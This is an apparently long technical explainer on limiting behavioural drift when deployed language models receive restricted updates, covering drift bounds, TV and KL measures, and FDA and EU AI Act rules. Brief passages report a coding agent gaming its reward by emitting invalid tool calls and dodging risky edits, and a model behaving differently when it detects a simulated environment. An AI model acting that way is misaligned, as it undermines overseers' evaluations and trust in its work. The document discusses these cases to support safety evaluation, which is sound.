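# Bounding Behavioural Drift from Restricted Parameter Updates in Deployed Models

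## Restricted updates and behavioural drift

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. Developers continue to change the parameters after release to correct faults, add knowledge or adapt the model to a customer. A restricted update limits the developer to changing a specified subset of the parameters or to making a specified kind of change. Behavioural drift is the difference between the outputs of the old and new versions on the same inputs.

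Behavioural drift from restricted updates matters mainly because of safety testing. A developer or a government institute evaluates one exact version, the tested model, and users may later receive another, the updated model. Even when an update changes only a small part of the network, the number of changed parameters is a poor guide to whether the old results still hold. Their position in the network is a better guide, at least to whether anyone can prove a limit on the drift.

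### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers. One example is Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 7.6 billion parameters. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 152,064 entries. An embedding matrix then maps each token to a vector of 3,584 numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token's position to which every later part of the network adds its output.

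The stream passes through 28 layers. Each has two parts, as Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, explain in their survey of low-cost ways to retrain models: attention, then a fully connected network. Attention carries information from one token to another. For every token it computes a query, a key and a value, each time by multiplying the stream vector by a matrix of weights and adding a bias term, a constant vector that is the same for every input. The query, for instance, is q = W_q x + b_q. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets how much of the other token's value flows across. The fully connected network then works on each position separately. In Qwen2.5-7B it expands the 3,584 numbers to 18,944, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result to 3,584 again. With x for the stream, a layer performs two additions:

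x ← x + Attention(norm(x))

x ← x + FullyConnected(norm(x))

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each entry by a learned factor.

After layer 28 a final normalisation rescales the stream once more and produces a vector h. The final matrix W, which has one row for each vocabulary entry, turns h into logits, z = Wh. A logit is the score of one possible next token, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities:

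pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7. Software then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a small shift at one step can change the text that all later steps depend on.

### Four ways to restrict an update

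The table gives the size of each restriction in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Restriction | What may change | Example in Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | The final matrix W | 152,064 × 3,584 = 544,997,376 weights |
| Bias terms only | Constants added to the outputs of layers or units | One added vector per layer: 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 numbers |
| Sparse set of weights | Individual weights chosen anywhere in the network | 0.01% of all parameters: about 760,000 weights |
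| Low-rank change (LoRA) | A weight matrix, but only by adding the product of two thin matrices | Rank 16 on one 3,584 × 3,584 matrix: 114,688 trained numbers |

In the table, "final layer" means the output matrix, not the 28th layer, which contains its own attention and nonlinear units. Qwen2.5-7B keeps its output matrix separate from its embedding matrix. Some models use a single matrix for both, so changing their output matrix also changes what enters the first layer.

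Qwen2.5-7B has biases only in its queries, keys and values. A vector added to the output of each layer is therefore a new parameter, and setting all 28 vectors to zero gives the tested model. Researchers call such a vector a steering vector when they use it to shift behaviour.

A low-rank change replaces W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. At rank 16, BA responds to at most 16 directions of its input and writes to at most 16 directions of its output, but it can alter all 12.8 million entries of the matrix in the table. The number of parameters a method trains can therefore differ from the number it changes, and Lialin and colleagues tabulate the two separately. BitFit trains only biases, so it trains and changes the same 0.05 to 0.1% of a model. LoRA typically trains 0.01 to 0.5% and changes about 30%. DiffPruning, a sparse method, trains twice as many parameters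 as the model has but changes 0.5% of the model's.

Training a weight may also leave it unchanged because of rounding. Developers usually store models such as Qwen2.5-7B in a format called bf16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. This allows 128 evenly spaced values from one power of two up to the next, and any number between two of these values rounds to the nearer one. A weight near 0.02 can therefore move only in steps of about 0.00012, and an update that shifts it by less than half a step doesn't change the stored weight.

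### Why developers want them

One reason to restrict updates is to save memory. Lialin and colleagues estimate that ordinary training needs 12 to 20 times as much GPU memory as the weights alone, largely because the training software stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter it adjusts. Freezing most of the parameters avoids most of this extra storage.

The other motive is that thorough evaluation of behaviour takes time and money, so developers do it at intervals. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual order of work as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. An institute's report on a model M still applies after deployment because users get the same M. If the weights keep changing during deployment, users get M′ and then M″, and the report describes a system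 that nobody is using any more.

The post illustrates this with an invented coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Many users who argue with a refusal have a legitimate purpose, such as an authorised penetration test. Over thousands of conversations, the updates make refusals rarer, although nobody has attacked the model. Its knowledge of software exploits may also grow as security researchers discuss their work with it. Constant re-evaluation creates its own problem, because the model then learns from the test prompts too, and training may come to favour passing the tests over being safe.

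The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposals include drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and automatically trigger re-evaluation if it drifted too far. Another proposal is to separate "stable" components, which carry the safety behaviour, from "plastic" ones that go on learning. Present models do not separate safety training from everything else. A restricted update is a modest attempt to create part of that separation, in the hope that a drift bound will follow. The post specifies neither the distance nor the threshold, and it concludes that the theory needed to supply them, including bounds on drift and triggers for re-evaluation, does not "exist in mature form."

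The same post judged continual learning at scale to be still a long way off for frontier models. Some coding products already change at a pace that makes the problem practical. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions users accept. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The company behind it, Cursor, then applied the method to its coding agent, Composer. In each cycle, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the system gathers billions of tokens from user interactions, computes an adjustment to all the model's weights and runs the result through evaluation suites. If the developers see no significant regression, they release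 it, as often as every five hours. (SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and Engadget, in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), reported that the product became Grok Build on 30 November 2026.)

Whether this counts as continual learning depends on the definition. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines it as updating a model's weights from deployment, which would include Composer. He also describes the view that developers may never need it if models can hold months of work in their context. Each version of Composer is still evaluated before release, though the whole cycle takes only a few hours. Jackson and colleagues describe their check as a guard against a version that is worse than the previous one. A long run of small declines could pass such a check at every step and still leave the model far from the version that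 began the run.

### Three claims about an updated model

A developer who releases a restricted update might assert any of the following:

- Only these parameters changed.
- Behaviour cannot have moved further than this.
- We measured the behaviour, and it stayed within our limits.

The parameter claim needs a comparison of two sets of weights, a bound on behaviour needs a proof, and a measurement of behaviour needs test results. People easily confuse these claims, usually by treating the parameter claim as if it established the bound.

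A simple case shows why that step fails. Suppose a developer adds one bias vector to the output of layer 28 of Qwen2.5-7B and changes nothing else. This adds 3,584 parameters to the existing 7.6 billion. If the vector is enormous, it swamps whatever the residual stream contained, and after the final normalisation rescales the sum, h is almost the same for every input. The parameter claim is still true, but the model is useless because it produces nearly identical next-token probabilities whatever the user types.

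Small edits can have large effects in working systems too. In *Weight Coding*, Subbian (2026) had an AI agent directly edit the weights of a 147-million-parameter image-search model at Pinterest, without ordinary training. A few edits raised recall@10, the share of relevant items among the first ten results, by up to 15 percentage points on held-out data. In live A/B tests, users saved 8.4 to 10.7% more items from the edited source. In another experiment, Subbian filled a module of 13.6 million parameters with random numbers, then searched over 2,448 mixing and normalisation parameters. The resulting model scored 9.8 points above the production version.

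In a similar case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small language model's weights in an experiment at MIT, and the small model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Both cases show that restricting an update to a small number of parameters does not necessarily keep the change in behaviour small. The figures do not estimate the effect of a typical small edit, because the agents were looking for edits with large effects.

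Measuring drift on a test suite also does not bound it on other prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary allows roughly 5 × 10²⁰ four-token prompts, and a test suite samples a tiny fraction of them. Composer's history shows the kind of behaviour that tests can miss. Its training at first discarded examples in which a tool call (a request to read a file or run a command) was invalid, and the model came to avoid the penalty for failure by emitting invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Test conditions can also distort the result. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes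 tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently in the two.

A bound can be true but of no practical use. Suppose somebody proves that no logit moves by more than 5. The gap between two logits could still change by 10, which would multiply the odds between the two tokens by about 22,000. That is far beyond any sensible tolerance, meaning the amount of drift the developer has agreed to permit. The bound may also apply to a different measure from the one the developer cares about. If that is how often the model refuses harmful requests over a long conversation, the developer needs a further argument to connect a limit on single logits to a limit on changes in the refusal rate. A bound makes measurement unnecessary only if it lies within the tolerance, uses the same measure and covers all the relevant inputs.

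Finally, unchanged behaviour does not prove that the parameters are unchanged. If someone swaps two of the 18,944 hidden units in one of Qwen2.5-7B's fully connected networks, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, 21,504 stored numbers change places but the network still computes the same function. The claim that an update changed only certain parameters therefore needs its own check. Bounds on behavioural drift often depend on this claim. For example, a proof about changes to the final matrix no longer applies if the update also altered a weight in layer 3.

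### The larger set is easier to bound

A limit on drift is harder to prove for an update to the 28 bias vectors added to Qwen2.5-7B than for an update to its final matrix, even though the matrix has about 5,400 times as many parameters.

For the same input text, the 28 untouched layers produce exactly the same h as they did in the tested model. If the final matrix changes by ΔW, the logits therefore change by ΔW h, which is a single matrix multiplication. The final normalisation keeps the length of h within a known range, so limiting the size of ΔW limits how far any logit can move.

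A bias vector added after layer 1 affects the 27 layers that follow. It shifts the queries and keys in those layers, which changes how much each token draws from the others, and it moves the operating points of the nonlinear units. The size of these effects depends on the text. A useful proof has to track the disturbance through every layer, and if it assumes the worst case at each one, the resulting bound can be far larger than any drift that occurs in practice.

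Drift that is easier to bound is not necessarily smaller. With no limit on ΔW, its 545 million free weights can make any token's logit arbitrarily high or low. Position also matters among the bias vectors, because the one added after layer 28 has only the final normalisation between it and the output matrix.

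## Setting the envelope before the update

An envelope sets written limits on a model's behaviour and on changes to its parameters. It replaces a promise that an update "won't affect safety", which no test can refute. The developer should write the envelope before making the update, because afterwards they can usually find some measure on which the new model looks like the old one.

To set an envelope for behaviour, a developer has to specify which inputs it covers, which behaviour it limits, how to measure a change, how much change to tolerate, and whether that tolerance applies on average or to every input. These choices depend on the purpose of the update. Suppose the developer adds the 28 bias vectors to Qwen2.5-7B so that a coding assistant will use a new software library. Answers about the library should change, and an envelope that covered them would rule out a successful update. The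 developer therefore names the requests whose answers may change and limits the drift on the rest.

The description of the inputs should also include the conditions of use. Results for short English questions are weak evidence about long conversations in which the model runs commands. Sampling settings also matter, because software often divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, a shift in one logit has twice the effect on the log-odds that it has at a temperature of 1. At zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so a tiny shift can change which token it picks when the top two logits are nearly equal.

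### Measuring the distance between two predictions

Suppose that only two tokens can start the reply to some request. The tested model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1. The updated model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Write p for the tested model's probabilities and q for the updated model's. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1

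Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions that share no possible token. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any event, such as "the reply begins with an apology". The total distance after several updates is at most the sum of the distances for each update, so if ten updates each move the prediction by at most 0.01, the last version's prediction is within 0.1 of the tested model's.

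The other common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

KL(q‖p) = Σᵢ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

Swapping the models gives KL(p‖q) ≈ 0.037, so an envelope has to state the direction. The two directions differ more when an update makes a rare token more common. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, TV is 0.01 and KL(p‖q) is also about 0.01, but KL(q‖p) is 0.082. KL(q‖p) weights each log ratio by how often the updated model produces the token, so it is better for detecting new behaviour. It takes more work to estimate over whole replies, because the developer needs fresh text from every updated version. To estimate KL(p‖q), the developer can reuse stored replies from the tested model.

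By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most √(KL/2), whichever direction KL is measured in. Many proofs bound the change in the logits, which limits both TV and KL. If no logit moves by more than ε, then TV is at most ε/2 and KL is at most ε²/2 at a temperature of 1, regardless of vocabulary size. A logit limit of 0.02 therefore keeps TV within 0.01 and KL within 0.0002 for each token.

### Limiting a score instead

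Developers often do not mind if a model's predictions change, as long as some property of them stays acceptable. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calling an update safe if the average of a chosen score stays within a limit. Their experiments use one minus the accuracy on an earlier task. For a language model, the score could be the share of harmful requests that it answers, which is one minus the refusal rate.

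A limit on a score leaves room for improvement. A model whose refusal rate rises from 95% to 99% passes, whereas the same rise would count as drift under a limit on distance. But a score covers only the behaviour it measures. The refusal rate could stay at 95% while the model began to refuse different requests, or gave worse advice on the ones it accepted. A limit on distance also covers properties that nobody thought to test. If the total variation (TV) distance between two models' distributions over whole replies to a prompt is at most 0.02, the probability of any feature of the reply differs by at most 0.02 between the models.

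A distance suits inputs where the update should make no visible difference, especially if the developer relies on a large collection of old tests. A score is better when the update should change the wording of many answers but must preserve a few properties that graders can judge reliably. Most envelopes will need a distance for some inputs and a score for others.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes a similar choice. One option compares capability profiles, which estimate a model's level in four cognitive domains. The other compares answers to individual test questions. These methods can give different results, because two models with the same profile may get different questions right. A model may also answer nearly every question as before but improve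 sharply on the hardest ones, which raises its estimated capability.

Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles, and they would add up the absolute changes across the domains so that successive changes in the same direction accumulate. For a safety limit, the largest single change may matter more, because a sum can hide a large rise in one dangerous capability when the other domains have not changed. Capability profiles also don't measure what the model is inclined to do. An assistant that no longer tends to refuse requests may have exactly the same capabilities as before, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave measures of such propensities to future work.

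Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA) measures how closely two models agree on individual answers. It compares the probabilities they give to the options in a multiple-choice test, then corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of 1 means that both models always put their full probability on the same option, and 0 means agreement at chance level. CAPA is awkward for measuring drift because an unchanged model can score below 1 against itself. For example, if a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every question with two options, its observed agreement with itself is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The correction for chance is also 0.82, so the score is 0. A developer who uses CAPA therefore needs the tested model's score against itself as the starting point.

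### How drift accumulates over a reply

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so KL adds up across tokens:

KL(whole text) = Σₜ E[KL(qₜ‖pₜ)]

Here qₜ and pₜ are the two predictions for token t, and E is the average over the texts the updated model may have written before token t. If every token contributes 0.0002, a 500-token reply has a divergence of 0.1.

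If both models sample using shared random numbers, arranged so that they choose the same token as often as possible, they agree at each step with probability 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between their next-token distributions. With a per-token TV of 0.01, the probability that two 500-token outputs differ can be as high as 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Keeping this probability below 1% would require a per-token limit of about 0.00002.

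The actual drift depends on the kind of change. Suppose that at every step the updated model has a 1% chance of producing a token that the tested model never uses. About 99% of its 500-token replies will contain that token, so the drift reaches the limit. Now suppose that at every step both models choose between two ordinary words, and the tested model picks the first 50% of the time while the updated model picks it 51% of the time. The per-token TV is again 0.01, but the TV over the whole reply is only about 0.18. The updated model uses the first word five more times on average, while chance typically moves the count by about eleven.

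KL separates these cases. A slight preference for one word adds only 0.0002 per token, while the divergence becomes infinite if the updated model can produce a token that the tested model never produces. This makes KL the better measure to accumulate across tokens in a proof about long texts. A logit limit of 0.02 gives a per-token TV of at most 0.01, but accumulating that over the whole reply gives a TV bound of 99%, which is too loose to be useful. The same logit limit gives a KL of at most 0.1 for the whole reply, and so, by Pinsker's inequality, a TV of at most 0.22.

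Even 0.22 may overstate the change that matters, because two replies that first differ at a comma can mean the same thing. But when an agent runs commands, a single token can determine whether the agent reads a file or deletes it.

### Average limits and rare harm

Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for help with a weapon, and an update makes the model comply with all of these requests but changes no other answers. The average TV over all requests is at most 0.0001, so the update passes a tolerance of 0.01 by a factor of at least 100. A tolerance of 0.01 allows completely different behaviour on 1% of inputs, which for Cursor's edit-prediction model would be about 4 million requests a day.

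The guarantee from Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues has the same limitation. It holds for any new training data, so it covers the worst-case update, but it bounds only an average over inputs. For example, requiring a 99% refusal rate doesn't restrict which requests fall in the other 1%.

Rare outputs raise the same problem within a single prompt, since KL and TV both sum over everything the model might write. A logit limit of 0.02 allows an unlikely token's probability to rise by about 4%. Over 500 tokens, these increases can compound to a factor of about 485 million. The probability of a particular harmful text could in principle rise from one in a trillion to about one in 2,000 while the distribution over full replies stayed within the TV limit of 0.22.

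A limit on drift for every input would exclude the weapon example, but only a proof can show that an update meets that limit. A practical compromise is to divide the dangerous requests into categories, limit the average drift in each, and judge the update by the worst category. Averaging over common requests then no longer hides drift on rare ones, though a finite test still leaves some sampling error.

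For the coding assistant that has to learn a new library, the envelope might look like this. The figures are only illustrations.

| Entry | Ordinary requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logged coding requests that do not involve the new library | A fixed list of requests in ten categories, including multi-turn conversations |
| Behaviour | Probabilities of all next tokens | Compliance, as a named grader judges it |
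| Measure | KL(q‖p), summed over the reply | Share of requests answered |
| Tolerance | 0.1 per reply | 1% |
| Average or worst case | Average over requests | Worst category, with an average inside each |
| Permitted parameter changes | The 28 bias vectors, each up to a stated length | The same |

The comparison should always be with the tested model, never with the previous update, so that small changes cannot add up unnoticed.

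### Rules for changes planned in advance

Medical regulation already has a procedure that resembles an envelope. If a manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, the US Food and Drug Administration can review future changes to an AI-enabled device when it reviews the device itself. The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025 and follows a December 2024 version, according to the National Law Review.

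The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) divides a plan into three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells a program that marks suspected fractures on X-ray images. It expects hospitals to buy new scanners and wants to retrain the program's final layer for each scanner model. The first part of the plan would name that layer and the purpose of retraining it. The second would specify the training images, a separate test set, the minimum share of fractures the program must find, and how to withdraw a failed update. The third would consider, among other things, whether improving results on new scanners might increase false alarms on old ones, and how the test would reveal this.

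If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the marketing submission, the manufacturer can make the described changes without a new submission for each. An update that altered an earlier layer of the fracture program would fall outside this plan, even if it changed fewer weights. The procedure covers medical devices, not general coding assistants, but it shows that a regulator can approve a kind of update before the updated model exists.

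The European Union's AI Act has a comparable clause for high-risk systems, which include many AI systems in employment, education and law enforcement. Before such a system reaches the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

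Pacchiardi and colleagues, who discuss both provisions, see a possible role here for a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour. They knew of no technique that provided such a limit and doubted that one would arrive soon, because nobody can in general predict what a network will learn from data it has not yet seen. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. It computes in advance which parameter values meet the requirement and moves any proposed update back into that set, so it does not need to predict the update. They tested it on image classification, hate-speech detection and adaptation to other languages. These results give some reason to be less doubtful, but they fall far short of guaranteeing how a frontier model will behave in long conversations.

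The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products under EU product law. For systems already in service on those dates, the Act generally applies only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer may therefore have to decide whether a restricted update is a significant design change, as well as whether it is a substantial modification.

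A system's legal position can change even if its parameters don't. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for a use that is not high-risk and later put to a high-risk use. If the envelope is defined for specific inputs, the new use would also fall outside it, because the tests did not cover that use.

### A compute threshold and a bias vector

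General-purpose models such as Qwen2.5-7B come under a separate part of the AI Act, where the treatment of an update depends first on who makes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider must keep the documentation up to date. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough measures at regular intervals and before key decisions.

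These duties do not depend on a set amount of behavioural drift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that developers disclose little about how often they update their models, so outsiders would also struggle to check when an assessment is due.

Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations in training). If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

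Suppose another company trains the 28 bias vectors in Qwen2.5-7B on 10 million tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 6 × 7.6 billion × 10 million ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. That figure is somewhat high, because training only biases skips part of the work, but it is still about 73,000 times smaller than the lower fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²². Writing in a vector by hand requires no training compute, even if the vector is large enough to make the model useless.

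The Commission reasons that anyone who spends a third of the original compute will probably have changed the model significantly. But a modification that uses little compute can also have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's edits to a small model showed. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. If refusals are likewise easier to remove than to add, the changes that matter most for safety may be among those that need the least compute.

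Staying below the compute threshold does not fully protect a modifier, because the underlying test is whether the model changed significantly. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only possible trigger, while the European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions only modifications above one third. Neither document is binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the Act's meaning. In practice, a company that has added only bias vectors can expect to stay below the threshold and has little reason under this rule to measure their effect.

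An envelope should list steering vectors among the parameters, wherever the developer keeps them. A constant vector added to the residual stream produces the same output whether the developer stores it as a bias term or separate software adds it while the model runs. Pacchiardi and colleagues, however, count the bias-only method BitFit among the techniques that alter a model and steering from activations among those that leave it unmodified.

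According to Orrick, the guidelines also don't specify whether successive modifications count together towards the one-third threshold. This could determine whether a company that repeatedly retrains a whole model becomes a provider. It hardly matters for bias-only updates, because at 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations each, the company would need about 73,000 of them to reach even the fallback threshold. However, the first update could already exceed any reasonable tolerance for drift.

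## Updating only the final layer

Only softmax comes after the output matrix, so limiting how far the matrix's rows move also limits how much the next-token probabilities can change for every possible input. But a limit tight enough to protect a particular 500-token reply allows only changes smaller than the rounding of the stored weights.

### From a row change to a logit change

The final normalisation in Qwen2.5-7B, known as RMSNorm, divides the residual stream vector x by the root mean square of its entries:

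x̂ = x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Without it, x̂ would always have length √d, where d is the number of entries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, note that ε can only make the vector shorter. For d = 3,584, its length is therefore at most 59.9. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain γᵢ to produce h. If g is the largest gain, ignoring signs, then

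‖h‖ ≤ g√d

This limit does not depend on the text, so it holds for any prompt. Some models use LayerNorm instead, which may also add a learned bias vector after the gains. If it does, the limit increases by the length of that vector.

A token's logit is the product of its row w in the output matrix and h. If an update changes the row by Δw, the logit changes by Δw·h, which cannot exceed the product of the two lengths:

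|Δz| ≤ ‖Δw‖ ‖h‖ ≤ ‖Δw‖ g√d

If the largest gain is 1, the developer can keep every logit within B = 0.1 of its old value by keeping the change to each row shorter than 0.1/59.9 = 0.00167.

Two refinements can tighten the bound with almost no extra computation. First, the developer can multiply each entry of Δw by its own gain before measuring the length, which gives |Δz| ≤ √d ‖γ⊙Δw‖. This helps when a few gains are much larger than the rest. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows why it works: the possible values of h lie on or inside an ellipsoid whose shape depends only on the gains. Second, the developer can subtract the same vector from every row change before measuring, because shifting all logits equally doesn't change the probabilities.

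### From logits to whole replies

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove limits on how much probabilities can change when the change in logits is bounded. They study the same weights run by different programs, but their result covers any difference in logits, including one caused by changed weights. It includes the two per-token limits given earlier for a temperature of 1: if no logit moves by more than B, KL is at most B²/2 and total variation is at most B/2. They also tighten the total variation limit to tanh(B/2) and prove that no token's probability changes by a factor of more than e^(2B).

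The factor contains 2B because a token's own logit can rise by B while all the others fall by B. The KL divergence is at most half the largest variance of the logit changes that occurs as the logits move from their old values to their new ones, and this variance is at most B² because every change lies between −B and B.

Over a 500-token reply, the KL limits add up and the probability factors multiply. The table gives the results for three values of B, along with the row change permitted when the largest gain is 1 and when the vector h can reach a length of 330. The second case is probably closer to the real model.

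| B | Row change, gain 1 | Row change, ‖h‖ up to 330 | KL per token | KL over 500 tokens | Largest factor for one 500-token reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00167 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | 2.5 | e^100 ≈ 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.02 | 0.00033 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.1 | e^20 ≈ 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 0.000017 | 0.000003 | 0.0000005 | 0.00025 | e ≈ 2.7 |

At B = 0.1, the total KL can reach 2.5 nats (natural-log units). Pinsker's inequality then gives a limit above 1 on total variation, which is uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. A particular reply could in principle become e^100 times more likely if every token in it gained the maximum amount. It is hard to imagine a real update doing this, but the proof does not rule it out. At B = 0.001, the probability of a harmful reply can rise from one in a trillion to at most 2.7 in a trillion.

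### Real gains and rounding

A largest gain of 1 simplifies the arithmetic but is probably too low. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that final-layer vectors have lengths of about 300 to 330 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 140 in Llama-3.1-8B. These lengths appear to be measured after the final normalisation, because they support the paper's assumption about vectors at that point. If so, the largest gain is at least about 5 in the Qwen model and 2.2 in the Llama model, and the permitted row changes shrink by at least the same factors. Anyone with the model file can replace these estimates with the exact gains.

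A row whose weights are typically about 0.02 in size has a length of about 1.2, so the permitted change of 0.0003 is about 0.025% of the row's length. The bound does not depend on that length.

The rounding of stored weights limits changes this small. Even with a gain of 1, a single bf16 step of about 0.00012 in one weight near 0.02 is seven times the allowance for the whole row at B = 0.001. Only weights smaller than about 0.004 can move within that limit. At B = 0.1, about 187 of the 3,584 weights in a row could each move by one step, or about six if h can reach a length of 330. Rounding a row of weights near 0.02 from 32-bit to bf16 typically moves it by about 0.0021, which exceeds the allowance of 0.00167.

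A developer could keep ΔW in a separate 32-bit matrix and add its contribution to the logits. That solves the storage problem but doesn't remove variation when the model runs. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 questions and compared the logits for the first token of each answer, using identical weights in each comparison. Switching from 32-bit arithmetic to bf16 moved the most affected logit by 0.26 on average. With bf16 throughout, processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone moved it by 0.28 and changed the most likely token for 1% of the prompts.

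A certificate for B = 0.1 or 0.001 therefore describes the effect of the update with everything else held fixed. This is still meaningful, because each configuration Wu and Xu tested gave exactly the same logits when they reran the first 25 prompts. But a user who sends the same prompt at a busy time and a quiet time may see a difference larger than the certified bound between the two models.

### What the bound can certify

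The bound is too tight for most updates meant to change behaviour visibly. Suppose again that a reply begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the tested model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9. With B = 0.1, the update cannot lower this below 0.88. Lowering it to 0.8 would require at least one of the two logits to move by at least 0.4. The bound is more useful as a limit on side effects, when the developer intends to change a few rows a lot and the others hardly at all.

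If the developer changes only one row, the result is stronger. The other logits stay the same, so the odds between any two other tokens do not change. The total variation distance for the next token is exactly the size of the change in the updated token's probability. If the name of a software library is a single token, an update that makes it more likely only affects other tokens by reducing their probabilities by the same proportion, at least until the name appears and changes the text that follows. But the name may consist of several tokens that also occur in other words, and the update makes those words more likely too.

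The bound can also certify complete replies when the software always picks the most likely token. Wu and Xu show that this token cannot change if its lead over the runner-up exceeds the gap between the largest and smallest logit changes, which is at most 2B. Of their 500 prompts, 461 had a lead of at least 0.25, so an update with B = 0.1 could not change the first token of those answers. A developer can apply the same check to every token of a stored reply. If all the leads exceed 2B, the updated model must produce the same reply, because each unchanged token leaves the input to the next step unchanged. Long replies often contain at least one near-tie, and this method cannot certify those replies.

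### The bound and the drift on real inputs

Measured drift is usually well below the bound, because drift reaches the bound only when h points in the same direction as the row change. If the directions of h were evenly spread, a row change of 0.00167 would typically move a logit by about 0.0017, about 1/60 of the limit of 0.1. With plain gradient descent, however, the change to a row is a weighted sum of the h vectors from the training examples, so it tends to have its largest effect on text that resembles those examples. A test suite of unrelated text may therefore show little drift.

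Converting logits to probabilities loosens the limit further. In Wu and Xu's comparisons, the average total variation distance was about 7% of the limit implied by the largest logit change. A few tokens have most of the probability, while the largest change among the 152,064 logits usually affects a token the model would almost never choose. These comparisons involved software changes, so an update that targets likely tokens could come much closer to the limit.

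For the same reason, the average size of the logit changes is a poor measure of drift. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this in ten open models by altering h. Alterations within the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least moved the logits less overall than alterations of the same length in random directions, but changed the predictions several times more on average. Leading candidates such as "cup" and "glass" often differ along these weakly amplified directions. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss in prediction quality. Xu changed h and not the matrix, but the same point applies to changes in the matrix, because a shift of 0.5 between two likely tokens matters far more than the same shift between two very unlikely ones.

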